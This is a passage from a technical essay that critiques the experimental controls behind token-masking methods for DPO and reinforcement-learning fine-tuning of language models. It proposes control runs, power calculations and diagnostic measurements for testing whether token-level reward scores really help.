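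The choice of cutoff is a bigger concern. Saini and colleagues also tried masks of about 25 and 100 types on Llama 3. The 50 types cover 36% of the tokens in held-out answers. Since each cutoff limits how common the added or removed types can be, we can work out roughly how much text the other masks cover:

| Types masked | Share of text masked | AlpacaEval 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0% | 50.43% | 2.15 |
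| 25 | 26–31% | 48.15% | 1.65 |
| 50 | 36% | 53.06% | 2.20 |
| 100 | 40–46% | 42.70% | 1.44 |

Masking the 25 most frequent types made the policy worse than plain DPO, masking the next 25 as well made it better, and masking another 50 lowered its score by more than ten points. If frequent words only diluted the signal, masking the first 25 should have brought part of the benefit. A softer version that gives frequent words smaller weights instead of zero scored 50.62%, hardly more than DPO. The method may have a very narrow optimum, or the runs may vary far more than the reported uncertainties suggest. If the cutoff of 50 was chosen because it did best on AlpacaEval 2, that would also inflate the result there. This concern is somewhat weaker because the same cutoff also worked for Qwen2.5, for which the paper reports no such search.

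### A random mask that removed almost nothing

As a random control, Saini and colleagues masked 50 randomly chosen types, which gave 50.18%, slightly below plain DPO. This is limited evidence that frequency matters, because the random and frequency-based masks match only in the number of types. Most entries in a vocabulary are rare, so 50 random ones cover very little text.

The paper's appendix reports that 52 frequent token types cover 37.6% of the text with the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, while a random selection needs about 20,900 types to cover as much. By simple proportion, 50 random types would cover roughly 0.1%, or less than one token in a typical answer of a few hundred tokens. The random-mask run was therefore almost plain DPO and didn't test the effect of dropping a third of the text. Saini and colleagues used the random selections matched for coverage to compare word statistics but didn't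 train a policy with them.

The failed control still gives a rough measure of noise. Masking 50 random, 50 medium-frequency or 50 low-frequency types probably removed little text, so these runs should be similar to plain DPO. They scored 50.18%, 49.72% and 49.55%, and all four runs fall within 0.9 points of one another. Frequency-masked DPO scored 2.6 points above the best of them, so its gain over DPO looks larger than noise. The drop with 25 types does too, which counts against the dilution theory. However, the four runs may have shared a random seed, and runs with different seeds could vary more.

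Tuning could also explain the gain. Saini and colleagues tried β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and both plain and masked DPO did best at 0.01, the lowest value. An even lower β might have helped plain DPO. A mask shrinks the margin, which slows the fall in the pair's weight, much as a lower β would. If the masked 36% of tokens carried 36% of the margin, plain DPO at β = 0.0064 would have the same pair weights as the masked run at 0.01. Running plain DPO at 0.0064 would show whether the mask did anything beyond effectively lowering β.

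### What shuffling the scores isolates

A better control keeps the mask's effect on each answer and changes only which tokens it selects. *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an identity that shows why. Let *g*<sub>t</sub> be the gradient from token *t* of an answer, *ḡ* the average gradient, and *m̄* the average weight, which for a 0/1 mask is the share of tokens kept. Then

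$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} m_t\, g_t \;=\; \bar m\, \bar g \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} (m_t - \bar m)(g_t - \bar g)$$

The first term weights the whole answer, while the second depends on which tokens the mask keeps. When training divides by the full length, a chosen answer with nine of its ten tokens kept counts three times as much as one with three of ten kept. This weighting resembles filtering the data for better answers, which a whole-answer score can do.

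Shuffling the mask within each answer doesn't change the first term and makes the second zero on average. Giving every token the weight *m̄* makes the second term exactly zero. The two controls can still train differently because a shuffled mask adds noise at every step. In DPO, the identity applies to each answer's sum, but the mask also changes the pair's weight.

Several recent methods for reinforcement learning include a shuffled run. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization*, reword mathematical problems without changing their answers and measure how much each token's probability shifts. Tokens that shift a lot get a lower advantage, since they may depend on the wording more than on the mathematics. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores the steps of an agent doing household tasks.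 The table sets these beside the two shuffled controls from earlier sections:

| Method and test | No fine-grained scores | Shuffled | Real scores | Share of the gain left after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (DATC), AlpacaEval | 37.4% | 32.6% | 49.6% | None |
| Zhai and colleagues (MRTPO), database queries | 71.6% | 71.0% | 73.2% | None |
| Pan and colleagues, five mathematics competitions | 12.6% | 13.7% | 17.7% | 20% |
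| *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, household tasks | 85.9% | 88.5% | 96.9% | 24% |

Most of the benefit depended on giving the scores to the right tokens or steps. The fifth that remained after shuffling in the mathematics experiment makes sense, because Pan and colleagues only lower advantages, so an answer with many unstable tokens still gets a lower total. They also ran the method with rewordings that did change the answer, which meant the scores no longer measured what they were meant to. The average fell to 11.7%, below training with no token scores. A similar test for a reward-model mask would compute the scores with the same model but put an unrelated prompt before the answer.

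All four methods use graded scores. Among hard masks, ConfPO beat a random selection of the same share of tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) compares its selected mask with one that drops 10% of tokens at random, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The selected mask scored 45.7% on AIME problems and the random one 35.0%. The scores were closer on the easier AMC competition, at 68.9% and 66.0%.

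Shuffling single tokens is too crude a control for a mask made of spans because it breaks up the phrase "feathered birds that bark". The real mask could then do better because connected text is better to train on, even if the scorer picked the wrong phrase. A fairer control moves the spans without changing their lengths. For example, shifting the mask four places to the left would keep "pollinate plants and are" in the rejected answer. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) similarly separates two levels for agents, with one control that shuffles tokens within each action and another that shuffles credit among the actions.

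Tests of a mask also need to control for token position, because reward-model scores can drift over the course of an answer. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* trained on only the first or only the last 20% of tokens in mathematical reasoning. The last 20% worked better, probably because those tokens are closer to the final answer, but both did much worse than training on all tokens. A reward-model mask that mostly keeps endings could likewise do well because of where its tokens are, rather than because the reward model identified useful ones.

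### Checking the scores before training

A check that takes much less compute than these runs can rule out some scorers first. In *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) averaged the token scores over each answer and asked whether right answers scored higher than wrong ones. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

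The scores measured how much more a helpful explanation raised each token's probability than a misleading one did. On AIME 2025 problems with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the AUC was 0.505. Five ways of training with the scores gave 24% to 34% accuracy, compared with 64% for training on final answers alone. On biology questions, with another model and scores based on the correct answer, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.92 and training improved accuracy. Two settings are too few to establish that AUC predicts whether training will help, but checking it takes minutes and the failed training runs were very expensive.

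Some scorers pass this check automatically. Attention shares and changes in the prefix score both add up to the reward model's score for the whole answer, however badly the model divides the credit among the tokens. Evaluating these scorers requires labels on parts of the answer or tests that replace one span at a time.

### Runs to compare

A full test needs several runs, each using a mask that differs from the real one in a single respect. Each of these masks should cover the same number of tokens as the real one in every answer, chosen or rejected, because a sign-agreement mask often keeps different shares of the two.

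| Run | What it has in common with the real mask | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | The data and the tuning effort | The mask does nothing |
| Random tokens | The number of masked tokens in each answer | Training on less text helps |
| Moved spans | The number and length of the spans | Training on connected phrases helps |
| One weight per answer | The share of each answer that counts | Favouring some answers helps |
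| Frequent words | The number of masked tokens in each answer | Dropping function words helps |
| First or last tokens | The number of masked tokens in each answer | Position explains the gain |

Every run should divide the loss in the same way. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) shows why for a random mask in reinforcement learning. If training divides each kept token's loss by the probability of keeping it, the gradient is the same on average as without a mask, but noisier. By the paper's rule of thumb, keeping 30% of tokens this way makes the gradient about 1.8 times as large. Without this correction, a random mask also shrinks the update. DPO has no exact equivalent of this correction, because its loss isn't a sum over tokens.

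β and the learning rate need retuning for each run, with the same number of trials. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the range should be wider. Tuning should use separate prompts from the final test, and so should the choice of baseline, neutral zone or number of masked types.

The number of repeated runs depends on how much results vary. If *s* is the standard deviation between training runs and *d* the difference to detect, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level takes about

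$$n \approx \frac{16\, s^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each kind. Hu and colleagues trained DATC with three seeds in each of four settings, and the standard deviation on AlpacaEval was between 0.85 and 1.59 points. At 1.2 points, three runs each are roughly enough to detect a difference of 3 points, but a difference of 1 point takes 23. On the instruction-tuned Qwen3 14B, DATC's lead over GRPO was only 0.86 points and its standard deviation was 1.59, so confirming that lead would take about 55 runs of each.

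Averages over several benchmarks are sometimes, but not always, steadier. In the database experiments of Zhai and colleagues, the standard deviation of the average ranged from 0.15 to 1.66 points. Confirming the 0.84-point gain from masked DPO could take two or three runs of each kind at the low end of that range, or more than sixty at the high end. Repeating only the evaluation doesn't help, because it doesn't capture the differences between training runs.

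### What to measure besides the score

Answer length is the first thing to check, because a mask can change it without improving the answers. If the mask usually keeps the end-of-text token in chosen answers and drops it from rejected ones, the policy may learn to stop earlier. Late in training on a Llama base model, DATC's answers averaged 498 tokens and GRPO's averaged 605, so longer answers can't explain DATC's higher scores there.

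The KL divergence from the starting model measures how far each policy has moved. It should cover every token in newly generated answers, including the kinds of token that the mask drops. If the reference model changes during training, as it did for Li and colleagues, KL should still be measured from the starting model. Comparing checkpoints at the same KL distinguishes a mask that improves learning from one that only makes the policy move less. This matters most when the unmasked method performs worse than the base model.

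A third measurement shows whether the mask did what it was designed to do. Take new pairs, label their tokens once with the frozen scorer, and divide them into four groups *G*: kept and masked tokens in chosen answers, and kept and masked tokens in rejected ones. For each group, calculate the average change in log-probability:

$$c_G = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{t \in G} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

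If a sign-agreement mask works, kept tokens become more likely in chosen answers and less likely in rejected ones, while masked tokens change much less. In the rejected bee sentence, the probability of "feathered birds that bark" should fall, and the probability of "Bees pollinate plants" should stay about the same. If both fall equally, the penalty has spread to the good text through the shared parameters, and the mask has failed to protect it. The random-mask run needs the same measurements for comparison, because some words change more than others under any training.

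The most direct test of the claim about hallucination is to collect false statements that the mask removed from chosen answers, then ask the trained policies similar questions. If plain training makes the policy repeat such errors more often and masked training doesn't, the mask has worked as intended. The facts should be checked by people or against reliable sources, because the reward model that built the mask would miss the same errors.

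### The result that would count

The token scores matter if the real mask beats all the controls, not just the unmasked run, by more than the variation between runs. The runs must have similar KL and answer length, and the test must not depend on the reward model behind the mask. If the random mask did as well as the real one, the benefit would come from training on less text. If one weight per answer did as well, the scorer would be working as a filter for whole answers. If the frequent-word mask did as well, the reward model would be unnecessary for this purpose, since counting words takes almost no compute.

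Replacing a growing share of the mask's labels, say 25%, 50% and 75%, with labels from random positions in the same answer would make the case much stronger. If the labels are responsible for the gain, it should shrink as more of them are replaced. Testing several shares is better than testing one because the results may be uneven, as they were when masking 25, 50 and 100 frequent types.

The other run reverses the mask, training the policy on the low-scoring tokens in chosen answers and the high-scoring tokens in rejected answers, while keeping the number of tokens the same. A reversed mask should do worse than a random one. If it does as well, the scores don't distinguish good text from bad in a way that training can use, even if the original mask beat plain DPO.
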